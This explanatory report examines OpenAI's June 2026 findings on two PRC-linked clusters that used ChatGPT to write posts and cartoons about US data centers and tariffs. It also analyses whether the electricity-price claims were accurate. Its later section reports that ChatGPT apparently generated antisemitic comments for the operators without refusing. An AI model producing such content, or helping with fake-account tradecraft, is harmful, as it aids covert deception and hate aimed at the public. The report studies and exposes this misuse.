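# OpenAI's June 2026 report on PRC-linked influence operations targeting US AI debates, and what was learned by August

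## What did OpenAI publish, and when?

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably in China. It explained the bans in a fourteen-page report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) The users had asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons about American technology policy. Accounts on the social network X, most likely fake, then posted them.

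The posts covered three subjects, and OpenAI banned two groups of accounts. The group it named "Data Center Bandwagon" produced comments and images that blamed data centers, the large computing sites that run AI systems, for higher household electricity bills. The group it named "Tech and Tariffs" attacked US import tariffs as an attempt to dominate technological competition. The third subject was OpenAI itself. A number of X accounts claimed that their ChatGPT user data had been compromised, which OpenAI says never happened. OpenAI found no sign that ChatGPT had written these posts, and it linked the accounts to "Tech and Tariffs" only through their behavior on X.

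Very few people seem to have seen the posts. OpenAI reported "no evidence of meaningful breakout", meaning that they did not spread noticeably beyond the operators' own accounts. *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026), a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, dates the activity to late 2025 and early 2026, months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI thought the choice of target made the operation worth publishing. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, an OpenAI official told reporters that this appeared to be the first China-linked operation the company had seen using its models to meddle in the data center debate. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it did not know the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears".

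Americans were arguing about data centers well before this. Residents worried about energy prices and the sites' effect on their surroundings, and in May 2026 protesters gathered at the Utah State Capitol in Salt Lake City to oppose a data center. According to E&E News' *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, the subject had become a flashpoint for the midterm elections by June.

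### The date of the report

OpenAI published the report on Wednesday 10 June 2026, not in August as some descriptions say. The announcement carries the June date, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) covered the release the same day. Two other pages on the company's website, OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) and OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), are dated 1 June, but neither can be older than the report. Each reprints one of the report's two case studies, adds no findings, and notes that the text first appeared in the June report. OpenAI seems to date such pages to the first of the month. An earlier page, OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025), is dated 1 October 2025, although the report it came from appeared on 7 October, the date of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious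 use of AI* (2025).

The confusion may well come from two similar announcements in the last week of August. On 25 August OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which describes ChatGPT accounts in Russia that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel and does not deal with operators in China. Two days later X announced that it had found 200 accounts posting about AI and energy, which it said were part of a suspected Chinese bot farm (a large stock of fake accounts under common control). TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* recounts how an outside researcher then checked X's statement. News coverage of the statement, including Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), also discussed OpenAI's findings and dated them to June. A search found no separate August report by OpenAI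 on China. The company's next known report on influence operations, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* of 8 October, concerns Russia and Iran, and its opening lines link back to the June report.

### What the terms mean

OpenAI uses the term "influence operation" for a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or a political outcome by people who hide who they are or what they want. Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, gave the classic example of the Russian troll farm at a live online event that OpenAI (2026) held on 25 June to discuss the report. A couple of hundred people in a room in St Petersburg ran social media accounts while posing as Americans. Nimmo pointed out that such accounts deceived readers about who was posting, but that most of the posts were ordinary opinions, such as that one candidate is better than another, and were not false or hateful.

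The same reasoning applies to data centers. The OpenAI speakers said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, can say in his own name that he dislikes America's data centers, but that it would be a problem if he made the same point through a fake account posing as an American. So checking whether a post about electricity prices is accurate doesn't establish whether it came from an influence operation or a sincere American.

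A cluster is a set of accounts that investigators judge to be under common control. One example from the event is a dozen people in a room, each with a ChatGPT account, who all write for the same collection of social media profiles. The number of ChatGPT accounts is a poor guide to the size of an operation. In a case OpenAI reported in October 2024, someone used a single connection to its models to write replies for what looked like hundreds of profiles, and gave the model a different personality for each. In the June report, the clusters that OpenAI banned consist of ChatGPT accounts, and the company did not publish how many there were. The accounts that posted the material are on X, and only X can suspend them.

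Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had exposed a Russian operation that placed articles in newspapers in sub-Saharan Africa under the name of an invented scholar with a supposed doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. In the June report, OpenAI mostly calls the accounts on X "likely inauthentic", meaning that they probably misrepresent who runs them. The hedge is reasonable because the company had to judge the accounts from outside.

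Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, and it comes with a degree of confidence. OpenAI wrote in June that both clusters "likely originated" in China. In August it used stronger wording for the accounts promoting the Israeli institute, writing that they "very likely" originated in Russia. An investigator may be fairly sure of the country, less sure of the organisation, and have no evidence about who gave the order. "PRC-linked" identifies only the country. OpenAI did not attribute either operation directly to the Chinese government, as the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop noted in *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT to stir debate*.

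### Who wrote the report, and what they could see

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, known inside the company as I2, produced the report. Its byline is "OpenAI", but CyberScoop names Nimmo as the author. He previously co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and later led threat intelligence at Meta. Albert Zhang, who presented the findings with him on 25 June, works on the misuse of AI by actors in China and was previously an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The event's host, Chris Nicholson, said the team had identified 61 misuse operations in a little over two years, a figure that seems to include scams and hacking as well as political operations.

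Nimmo described I2 as the next line of defence after the models themselves. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, but that does not work for political posts. A voter who cannot find the right words and someone in Chinese law enforcement with a stock of fake profiles can make nearly the same request for a tweet supporting a candidate. Refusing all such requests would be overkill, so the investigators look at the language of the prompts, the time zone, the topics and whatever users reveal about themselves. AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, do the first sorting and discard most of the false alarms.

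A human investigator then has to try to disprove the case. The alternative explanation is always that the user is a real person commenting on their own country for their own reasons, and some investigations end because that explanation fits better. If the investigator still suspects an operation, they present the evidence to colleagues and seek internal approval. The procedure is sensible, but it all happens inside OpenAI. Outsiders can look up a post on X, but they can't read the full record of the prompts, so they have to rely on what the company chose to describe.

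The prompts also make the report valuable, because they let OpenAI read the instructions behind a post, while a social network sees only the finished post and the account that published it. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, one instruction was that the cartoons show President Trump and leave out Xi. Users in both clusters also had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which few outsiders ever see. The reports from "Data Center Bandwagon" covered topics such as how to keep an account active when a platform is looking for fakes.

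Once a comment leaves ChatGPT, OpenAI has to look for it on other sites much as a member of the public would, without the login records that X or Meta hold. For example, OpenAI had a planning document from the "Data Center Bandwagon" users on how to build up Facebook accounts, and Nimmo said that "as far as we can tell" they were active there as well as on X, but the data center posts reproduced in the report all come from X. Companies can find more of this activity by sharing leads. At the end of 2024, OpenAI gave Meta information about a scam network in Cambodia. Meta found far more accounts than OpenAI had sent it, and the information it shared in return led OpenAI to more scam centers.

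I2 would probably also miss a team that worked entirely with another company's model. OpenAI's previous threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, described a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. The June report is good evidence that these two operations existed. Because OpenAI sees only what Nimmo called "our little slice of the AI world", the report cannot show how many others there were or whether these two were typical.

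OpenAI also has a stake in the debate. It has sought funding to build data centers in the United States, as CyberScoop pointed out, and it was a target of the false claims about ChatGPT. It published the June announcement under "Global Affairs", where it has also published its policy proposals, whereas it published the February report under "Security". The introduction's tone fits the "Global Affairs" heading, with OpenAI calling AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership and warning of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". The case studies are much drier, and OpenAI never claims in them that foreign propaganda created the opposition to data centers.

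That difference in tone became explicit at the end of the June event. Nicholson, of the Global Affairs staff, summed up by saying that Americans with legitimate opinions "are getting influenced" by such campaigns. Nimmo replied more cautiously that they could be, "if they see the operations at all", and that these operations had had no impact before OpenAI took them down.

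## What did the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts do?

The "Data Center Bandwagon" users wrote mainly for Americans, producing English comments and pictures about electricity prices. They also wrote for Chinese people living abroad, trying to harass a well-known dissident and several political commentators and to encourage criticism of the United States.

### From a news story to a post on X

In its main example, OpenAI describes users who started from a regional newspaper's reporting on an electricity auction. It names neither the newspaper nor the company that held the auction, but one story fits the description well. On 29 December, the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025), a local news site, reported on a capacity auction held by PJM, which runs the power grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. In a capacity auction, a grid operator pays power suppliers to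 be available at future times of peak demand. The price reached the federally approved cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day, and PJM still fell 6,623 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. According to the article, higher auction prices usually raise household bills, though how much depends on the utility and on state oversight.

A story like this gave the users most of their material. They reached ChatGPT through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China. They wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and asked for comic strips about the auction prices and short comments to post. They also told ChatGPT to argue that peak demand was driving up capacity prices, that the new demand came from data centers and AI applications, and that ordinary households would end up paying.

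Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the comments and images. They added links to genuine news stories about the auctions and about data centers' power use, along with hashtags such as #capacityauction, #datacenters and #datacentersuccess.

Evidence pointing to the Southern Maryland Chronicle emerged in August, when X published screenshots of posts from suspected Chinese accounts. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* reported that those accounts had shared one of the site's articles about data centers. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched for #capacityauction and found posts from January. Several linked to local coverage of the same PJM auction, TNW reported. Linvill was sure that X's accounts and OpenAI's case were connected. DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet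 Observatory, was nearly as sure, writing in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that OpenAI had exposed what looked like some of the same network.

The dates also fit, since the auction was in mid-December, the article appeared at the end of that month and the posts followed in January. OpenAI may still have meant a different paper, because any local newsroom in PJM's territory had reason to cover the auction. The Chronicle's owner, David Higgins, told the Washington Free Beacon that the site had no relationship with the accounts and had not paid for or authorised any promotion.

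Much of the users' story had a factual basis. In its announcement, PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 megawatts of a 5,250-megawatt rise in its forecast of peak demand to data centers. One of its executives said that their demand "continues to far outstrip new supply". But the users narrowed the story. The Chronicle had also quoted Gene Yaw, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, who blamed rising prices on policies that had closed power plants too early. The prompts, as OpenAI describes them, blamed only data centers and AI. Nimmo told CyberScoop that the operation was "jumping onto the bandwagon" of an existing domestic debate, which is presumably how the cluster got its name.

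The hashtags were a poor choice. Few people outside the energy business are likely to search for #capacityauction, and its obscurity later made the posts easy for Linvill to find. The tag #datacentersuccess is odd for a hostile campaign because it reads like an industry slogan. OpenAI does not comment on it. The users may have hoped to reach people who follow good news about data centers, or they may just as well have misjudged the English. CyberScoop found some of the Chinese operators' images clunky, with blunt messages that showed little familiarity with English or with what spreads online.

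### The pictures and the people behind them

The cartoons made the same argument with less detail. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) describes executives and robots carrying off bags of money while "ordinary people" bear the costs of AI. According to TweakTown, a similar cartoon that X published in August showed developers holding bags of cash, with a complaint in the caption that data centers get subsidies "while we foot the bill".

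Prices were clearly the main theme, but *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, also mentions posts warning that data centers could overload the grid and cause blackouts. OpenAI's written description covers only demand and costs. X's statement in August mentioned claims about strain on the grid, which makes the blackout warnings plausible.

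Sometimes the users took an existing generic image about the electricity market and had ChatGPT add text suggesting that ordinary people were subsidising AI infrastructure. OpenAI reproduces one example, showing a plain picture of a data center next to the edited version that a probably fake account posted on X. Anyone with basic image software could have made these edits, so ChatGPT probably helped mainly by supplying the English wording and saving time.

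OpenAI says that the users posed as Americans "from a variety of backgrounds", but its report gives no names, home towns or jobs for the people who supposedly worried about data centers. The pretence is still visible in the caption about footing the bill, where "we" means American electricity customers, although the people who ordered the cartoon were probably in China. A link to a small local paper may also have made an account look as if it belonged to someone in the area.

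Short comments were already common in such operations before 2026, though on other subjects. A year earlier, GBH (2025), a public broadcaster in Boston, reported on a Chinese operation that OpenAI called "Sneer Review", which had used ChatGPT to write short comments for TikTok, X and other sites.

### The second audience

The users targeted individuals in their work on overseas Chinese. They asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li", and then for short comments insulting him to direct at the X account his team runs. They also tried to harass the political commentators Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi and whoever runs the X account @SydneyDaddy1. OpenAI's February report had already described similar harassment of Li by a person associated with Chinese law enforcement.

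These targets are unrelated to electricity, but they fit a team that takes on whatever its clients want. OpenAI suspects that the users worked for a private technology company that served Chinese provincial governments.

In their other project for this audience, the users wanted a former Chinese police officer who lives in the United States to criticise the country and expose its "dark side". They asked ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber urging that the former officer speak about the failures of American policy. The messages were written as if from invented senders, including Chinese immigrants in the United States, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. OpenAI does not make clear whether the YouTuber and the former officer are the same person.

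If the plan had worked, the criticism would have come from a real person who might have believed that real viewers were asking for it. YouTube could have removed the fake accounts but would have had little reason to remove the resulting video. The method could therefore be more useful to an operator than a cartoon posted by an account with no followers. OpenAI does not say whether the users sent any of the messages or whether the former officer responded.

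OpenAI's claim that the tactic "appeared to be" new is narrow. Chinese operators had approached influencers before, and the person in the February case had also planned to work with influencers and to impersonate Americans. The new element seems to be the use of made-up immigrants to encourage an influencer who might criticise the United States anyway.

### What ChatGPT did and what it refused

ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li, the only refusal OpenAI mentions in the case study. It did write comments about electricity prices, draw cartoons and add text to existing images.

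The users also had ChatGPT do a lot of clerical work. It pulled usernames out of text, put X or YouTube links in front of them, stripped out hyperlinks and formatted data for worksheets. OpenAI does not explain what the worksheets were for. They may have been used to track targets and the team's own posts, or to show a client what a contractor had done. The users also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms at once.

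OpenAI reports that the users asked for the code, but not whether ChatGPT supplied it or whether it worked. It also doesn't say whether the model provided the information about Li or wrote the messages to the YouTuber.

The one refusal makes sense because a request to insult a named dissident is objectionable no matter who makes it, while anyone might want a comment about electricity bills or help with a list of links. The refusal may not have helped Li much, since the users could have written the insults themselves or tried another company's model. OpenAI does not report whether they did.

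### The work reports

The users asked ChatGPT to write and edit reports on their own work, and they uploaded a document about their aims and methods. In these texts they described general goals that went well beyond data centers. They wanted accounts that would last and be believed, and appealing content to attract a larger audience in the regions they were targeting.

One report, which dealt only with Facebook, recommended building up realistic characters with everyday lives, who would first post about lifestyle, current affairs and professional topics. The accounts would then interact with one another to spread a message and make the attention it received look natural. The users had studied how Facebook's groups, pages, hashtags, recommendations and reporting tools work. They planned to combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements and test which subjects and formats did best with which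 audiences.

OpenAI took this as a sign of a more sophisticated operation. The document shows that the team had thought about the problem and planned to stay on American platforms for a long time, but it is weaker evidence of what the team could do. People tend to make themselves look good in work reports, especially if a manager or a client will read them. ChatGPT may also have written some of the text, and a chatbot can easily produce a professional-sounding plan for social media.

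On X, the group did almost the opposite of what the Facebook report recommends. TNW reported that, by Linvill's count, each account he found had posted only two or three times before X suspended it. That is too few posts about a capacity auction to establish a believable character. Any accounts the group ran on Facebook may have been more convincing.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not say how many ChatGPT accounts it banned or when it banned them, and it did not name the suspected company. The case study also includes no dates for the activity and none of the prompts in full.

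There may be good reasons for some of these omissions. Naming the former police officer, for example, could expose a person who did nothing wrong. But the missing company name matters because FDD called on the US government to expose and sanction Chinese contractors that run influence operations, and the government can't sanction a company it hasn't identified. OpenAI does not say whether it gave the name to the authorities privately.

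The most useful missing figure is the share of the group's work that dealt with data centers. OpenAI says Americans were the main audience, but it gives no totals for comments or images and no breakdown by subject. The users may have had instructions to campaign against American data centers for months, or they may have tried the subject briefly after the December auction and moved on. DiResta similarly asked whether the accounts that X found belonged to a dedicated campaign or to a much larger spam operation in which data centers were one theme. OpenAI has the prompts, so it could probably answer that question for its own cluster.

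## Were the posts right that data centers raise electricity bills?

The posts were mostly right, at least about the region they probably referred to. OpenAI did not name the grid operator, but several of the posts that Linvill found linked to coverage of PJM's December 2025 auction. There is strong evidence that data centers raised prices in that auction. Their effect on household bills is more modest, and most of the rise in PJM's wholesale power costs in 2026 came from other sources.

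### How a capacity auction works

Some power plants run only on the hottest or coldest days, and may not earn enough from selling electricity to stay open. A capacity auction gives their owners a second income for promising to keep the plants available. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, describes the process.

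PJM first forecasts the highest demand it will face in a year that runs from June to May. Utilities tell PJM about large new customers, which is how most of the expected data center demand enters the forecast. PJM then adds a reserve large enough that supply should fall short on no more than about one day in ten years. Power plants offer capacity at a price, as do customers willing to cut their use when supplies are tight. Apart from some local adjustments, PJM pays the same clearing price to every supplier whose offer it accepts, including plants that have been running for decades.

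Small changes in demand can move this price a lot. On PJM's standard scale, the price is at its maximum when the available capacity is 99% or less of what the grid needs. It falls to half the maximum at 101.5% and to zero at 106%. The forecast for the December auction included a one-year rise in data center demand of nearly 5,100 megawatts, which was more than 3% of the total PJM needed.

A household's electricity supplier pays PJM for the capacity its customers need and recovers the cost through their bills. Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, so PJM's capacity auction affects their customers less. New Jersey's suppliers buy nearly all their capacity at auction, which leaves households there exposed to auction prices.

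### What the price means for one household

A household's capacity cost is its share of peak demand in megawatts, multiplied by the clearing price and the number of days. At the December auction's price of $333.44 per megawatt per day, a home that uses 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) when the grid is under the most strain costs its supplier $1.00 a day, or about $30 a month. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, the same home would have cost 9 cents a day, or $2.60 a month.

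| Year (June to May) | Clearing price per megawatt per day | Cost for 30 days at 3 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.60 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $24.29 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $29.63 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $30.01 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $29.25 |

The 3 kilowatts are an assumption. A small apartment may use much less at the peak and a large house with electric heating much more, and the cost changes in proportion. The calculation also assumes that the supplier buys all its capacity at auction and passes on the full cost at once. It ignores reserves and local price differences. New Jersey's price for 2024/25, for example, was already $53.31, so the later increase was smaller there than in most of the region.

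Most of the increase came in June 2025, when the 2025/26 price took effect, and a smaller rise followed in June 2026. The December auction that the posts complained about set a price only 1.3% above the previous auction's, and households will not pay it until June 2027. Someone who wrote in January 2026 that data centers had already pushed up bills could still have been right, but the increase would have come from an earlier auction.

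The price would have risen much further without a temporary cap. Federal regulators approved the cap after Pennsylvania's governor complained about the cost of the auctions. PJM put the uncapped price for 2027/28 at $529.80, according to Calpine Solutions' *PJM's 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025). At that price, the same home would pay about $48 a month.

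### How much of the cost comes from data centers?

The best estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. It compares each auction's actual result with a simulation that leaves out data center demand. For 2027/28 the difference was $6.5 billion, or 40% of the $16.4 billion total, Utility Dive reported in January 2026. If the same proportion applied to the household's cost, data centers would account for about $12 of its $30 a month.

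About $6.2 billion of that sum was for data centers that did not exist yet but might open in time. Capacity has to be bought in advance, so customers can end up paying for demand that never arrives. These forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Lahvis and colleagues note that in the summer of 2025, demand in two of PJM's zones was 12% and 14% above the forecast, while in three others the large new loads that utilities had predicted never appeared.

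Customers also got very little extra capacity for the money. In the 2026/27 auction, data center demand raised total payments by 82.1% but the amount of capacity PJM bought by only 0.7%. For 2025/26, the year of the big jump, the increases were 174.3% and 1.7%. Those figures imply that without data centers the price that year would have been roughly $100, still more than three times the previous year's price. Data centers therefore explain most of the jump, but a good part of it had other causes. For example, PJM had also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which reduced the amount of capacity that counted.

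Costs stayed high in the most recent auction, in July 2026. According to BTW Media, Monitoring Analytics attributed $6.3 billion of the auction's cost to data centers, bringing the data center total over four auctions to $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity costs.

These estimates rely on simulated auctions that may slightly understate what prices would have been without data center growth. If prices had stayed low, the owners of some old plants might have closed them, which would have raised prices. But the price cap also limited the increase attributed to data centers. Without the cap, data centers would have raised payments for 2027/28 by 283% instead of 65.5%.

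Monitoring Analytics is also an advocate in this debate. Its *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) argues that new data centers should bring their own power plants or pay for new ones under 15-year contracts, citing the firm's estimate that data centers had already imposed $23 billion in capacity costs on existing customers. That gives the firm a reason to emphasise the figure, but PJM, whose own proposal it was criticising, agrees that data centers are the main source of new demand. PJM expects demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030 and attributes about 30 of those to data centers.

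PJM puts more weight on the supply side. It blamed the December shortfall on both a surge in data center demand and "the realities of global supply chain friction". New gas plants have become much more expensive. Plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 cost at most about $1,430 per kilowatt, while some estimates from early 2026 put new ones at about $3,000. Gas turbine manufacturers have long order backlogs, and new gas projects in PJM have taken an average of 7.4 years to go from application to connection agreement.

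The two explanations are compatible. Data centers can open within two or three years, much faster than the power plants needed to supply them. If developers could build plants as quickly, the same demand would probably have raised prices less and for a shorter time. In their prompts, the users blamed only data centers, which leaves out the slow construction of power plants.

### The rest of the bill

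Capacity is only one part of the wholesale cost of electricity, which is only part of what a household pays. According to Monitoring Analytics' August *Market Monitor Report* (2026), wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, up from $79.57 a year earlier. Without the effect of data centers on capacity prices, it would have cost $106.05.

The difference, $10.48, is 9% of the wholesale cost. For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours, which is also an assumption, it comes to a little over $9 a month. This is reasonably close to the $12 from the auction calculation, given that the two figures cover different years and that homes tend to use more of their power at peak times than factories do.

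Nearly two thirds of the increase from 2025 to 2026 came from the price of the electricity itself. In January, during a winter storm, the total wholesale cost averaged $191 per megawatt-hour. Natural gas also became more expensive. Penalty prices that apply when power lines reach their limits contributed the most to higher energy prices in the first half of the year. Monitoring Analytics argues that PJM usually triggered these penalties incorrectly.

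Data centers may have contributed to some of this too, because they use a lot of electricity and add load to the lines. The 9% covers only their effect through the capacity market, not their total effect on bills. It does show that blaming data centers for the whole increase in 2026 would have been wrong.

Average bills in New Jersey rose roughly 17 to 20% in 2025. Lahvis and colleagues attribute this partly to capacity prices, whose share of wholesale costs across PJM rose from 6.5% in 2024 to 15.8% in 2025.

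### When more demand can lower rates

New demand can also make electricity cheaper. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, since a power line costs about the same however much electricity it carries. If a large new customer uses spare capacity on existing lines and pays its share of the fixed costs, everyone else's share falls.

PJM's figures for transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, show how large this benefit might be. Transmission cost $19.38 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026. If customers had used 5% more electricity without any new lines, the cost would have fallen to about $18.46. The household using 900 kilowatt-hours would have saved 83 cents a month, far less than the $9 it paid because of data centers' effect on capacity prices.

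Even that saving did not appear. Total transmission costs rose about 8% from the year before while electricity use rose less than 2%, so each unit of electricity cost more to carry.

Whether new demand helps or hurts other customers depends largely on how much spare capacity the grid has. PJM had a surplus for many years, and at the 2024/25 price of $28.92, another data center would probably have added little to anyone's bill. Once the surplus was gone, each new data center helped push up the price all customers paid for capacity, including the capacity they already used.

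Data centers can also reduce the problem by using less power when supplies are tight. Lahvis and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found PJM could accommodate 76 gigawatts of new demand if those customers accepted average cuts of 0.25% a year. They also cite a March 2026 study by Yury Dvorkin and Abraham Silverman, who estimated that connecting data centers on such terms would cost $15 to $16 billion a year less than guaranteeing them power at all times. That study compared two ways of serving data centers, so it does not show that other customers would pay less than they would without any data centers.

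The fixed-cost argument is therefore sound for a region with spare capacity in its power plants and lines, or for a data center that pays for its own supply. It poorly describes PJM in January 2026, when the posts appeared.

### True claims from false accounts

Some coverage of OpenAI's findings was sceptical for this reason. TechSpot put "claiming" in quotation marks when describing the accounts' posts about electricity prices, and remarked that Americans' opinions hardly needed swaying. The sceptics are right about the main claim, because data centers raised capacity prices in PJM and households paid part of the cost.

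The cartoons are more debatable. They were wrong to show executives carrying off the money, because capacity payments go to the owners of power plants. Most of those plants already exist, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated that only 7% of projected payments through 2033 would support new supply. But AI companies do benefit if other customers share the cost of serving them, which is also Monitoring Analytics' complaint, and "subsidy" is a fair word for that in a political argument.

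FDD also found warnings about blackouts among the posts, and these had some basis too. In July 2026 PJM (2026) announced that its latest auction had fallen 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, leaving a reserve of 14.7% instead of the roughly 20% it wanted. PJM said this meant "a greater level of risk" but not necessarily that it would be unable to supply its customers. A post could therefore reasonably have presented blackouts as possible, but not as certain.

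None of this contradicts OpenAI's main objection, which was that the operators hid who they were and why they were posting. OpenAI called the debate "legitimate" and described public concern about energy prices as already existing. It used the words "entirely false" only for the claims that ChatGPT user data had been compromised. It did not call the posts about electricity prices false, but it also did not say how accurate they were.

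A fake account can make true claims, but its false identity matters more when readers have only its word to go on. Readers can check an accurate news story it links to without trusting the account, but they can't check a complaint about its own electricity bill, and there may be no bill. Several fake accounts making the same complaint can also make an opinion look more common than it is.

Dismissing the claim about prices because Chinese operators had repeated it would be just as much of a mistake. Monitoring Analytics published its $6.5 billion estimate on 5 January 2026, the month the posts appeared, and based it on auction data unrelated to the accounts on X.

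## What did the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts do, and what was falsely said about ChatGPT?

The "Tech and Tariffs" users asked ChatGPT for comments in bulk, specifying the number, a short character limit and a colloquial tone. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism or abuse. A chatbot suits this work because it can word each comment differently, which makes the accounts look more like separate people. Accounts that all post the same sentence are easy for a platform to spot.

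Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the comments, mostly in English, along with cartoons. OpenAI did not publish the number of comments.

### The campaign against "Tech Dominance"

The users' most distinctive subject was technological competition between the United States and China. They commented on tariffs, AI, 5G mobile networks, industrial resilience, "new energy" (a Chinese term for industries such as solar power and electric cars) and rare earths (metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic devices). They presented American policy in all these fields as a single effort to dominate technology and write the rules for other countries.

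The cartoons were blunter. Axios describes one in which Trump, wearing American flag trousers with the words "America First", swings a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" into a wall labelled "Global Future". Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) describes another, in which Trump saws apart the ladder he is standing on.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration openly made global technological dominance a goal, so the label on the mallet was close to the government's own wording. The cartoonists added that this goal threatens everyone else, which is an opinion and can't be checked the way a claim about electricity prices can.

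OpenAI does not explain why the users wanted only Trump in the cartoons, with no imagery of China or Xi. One likely reason is that both countries had restricted trade. CyberScoop pointed out that Xi has also used tariffs, and in October 2025 China tightened its controls on rare earth exports just before Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Including Xi would have reminded readers of this, and a cartoon of Trump alone could pass for the work of an American critic.

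The instruction may reflect the users' working environment more than any plan to deceive Americans. Chinese censors are very sensitive about caricatures of Xi, and someone who works for the authorities might keep him out of every cartoon as a precaution.

These posts seem less well adapted to American readers than the ones about electricity. In a March 2026 Harris poll cited by Axios, seven in ten Americans said that Trump's tariffs had made them pay higher prices. The users could have drawn a family looking at a shopping bill, but the two cartoons that journalists described have nothing to do with prices. Probably few voters worry about who writes the rules for 5G.

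### Other languages and other targets

The users also wrote for readers outside the United States, asking for content in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. OpenAI says the operation accused America of isolationism, "hegemonism" (Chinese official language for a great power's domination of others) and backstabbing its allies by valuing profit over loyalty.

OpenAI does not say which message went with which language, but the charge that America is unreliable fits all three audiences. Italy and Japan are treaty allies of the United States, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. Beijing would benefit if people there came to see America as unreliable. The other two charges, that America is isolationist and that it is hegemonic, are hard to reconcile, since an isolationist country withdraws from the world rather than trying to run it,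 but someone who reads one short comment at a time might not notice.

The users also asked for large batches of comments in Chinese, on a wider range of subjects. According to Reuters, these were for the comment sections of Chinese-language articles. The users wanted to make the PRC look good, attack the United States and Israel, and harass Chinese dissidents. OpenAI does not name the dissidents in this case. The users also spread antisemitic claims, such as "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion", a version of the old conspiracy theory that Jews secretly control money and the press.

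OpenAI lists the antisemitic comments among the material that the users "generated" and mentions no refusal. ChatGPT could have refused these requests without knowing who the users were, just as it refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying for the other cluster.

OpenAI does not reproduce the antisemitic comments. ChatGPT may have written the slogan itself or reworked text that a user supplied. In either case, OpenAI's description implies that the model's safeguards failed, and the company does not discuss why.

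OpenAI says it cannot determine why the users chose an American model. It notes that the Chinese operators in its February report had emphasised Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Doing so would have prevented OpenAI from seeing the prompts. The users may have preferred ChatGPT's writing, or they may not have expected anyone to look at their prompts.

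### The request for a monitoring system

Some of the cluster's work had no foreign audience. The users asked ChatGPT to assess the public opinion risks around protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai, traffic enforcement, incidents involving the police, and petitioning, the Chinese practice of taking a grievance to higher authorities. They also asked it to propose a concept for an AI system that would monitor what people write online.

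The system would monitor the social media accounts of "key persons" and automatically copy any information the users defined as "harmful". It would store logs and download videos so that software could analyse the meaning of the content on a large scale. It would also send an alert when it detected a risk. OpenAI does not say what the users counted as harmful, but given their other requests, the term could easily have covered a video of a protest or a complaint about a police officer.

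ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts that amplified US data center electricity price* says the model "declined to help with collection". OpenAI says only that the answer left this out. The model may have refused that part of the request, or it may have written a generic answer that happened to skip it.

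The difference matters for judging the safeguard. If the model refused because of the request's purpose, it would probably refuse again, but if it only gave a vague answer, a more specific question might have produced a more useful one. OpenAI does not say whether the users tried again.

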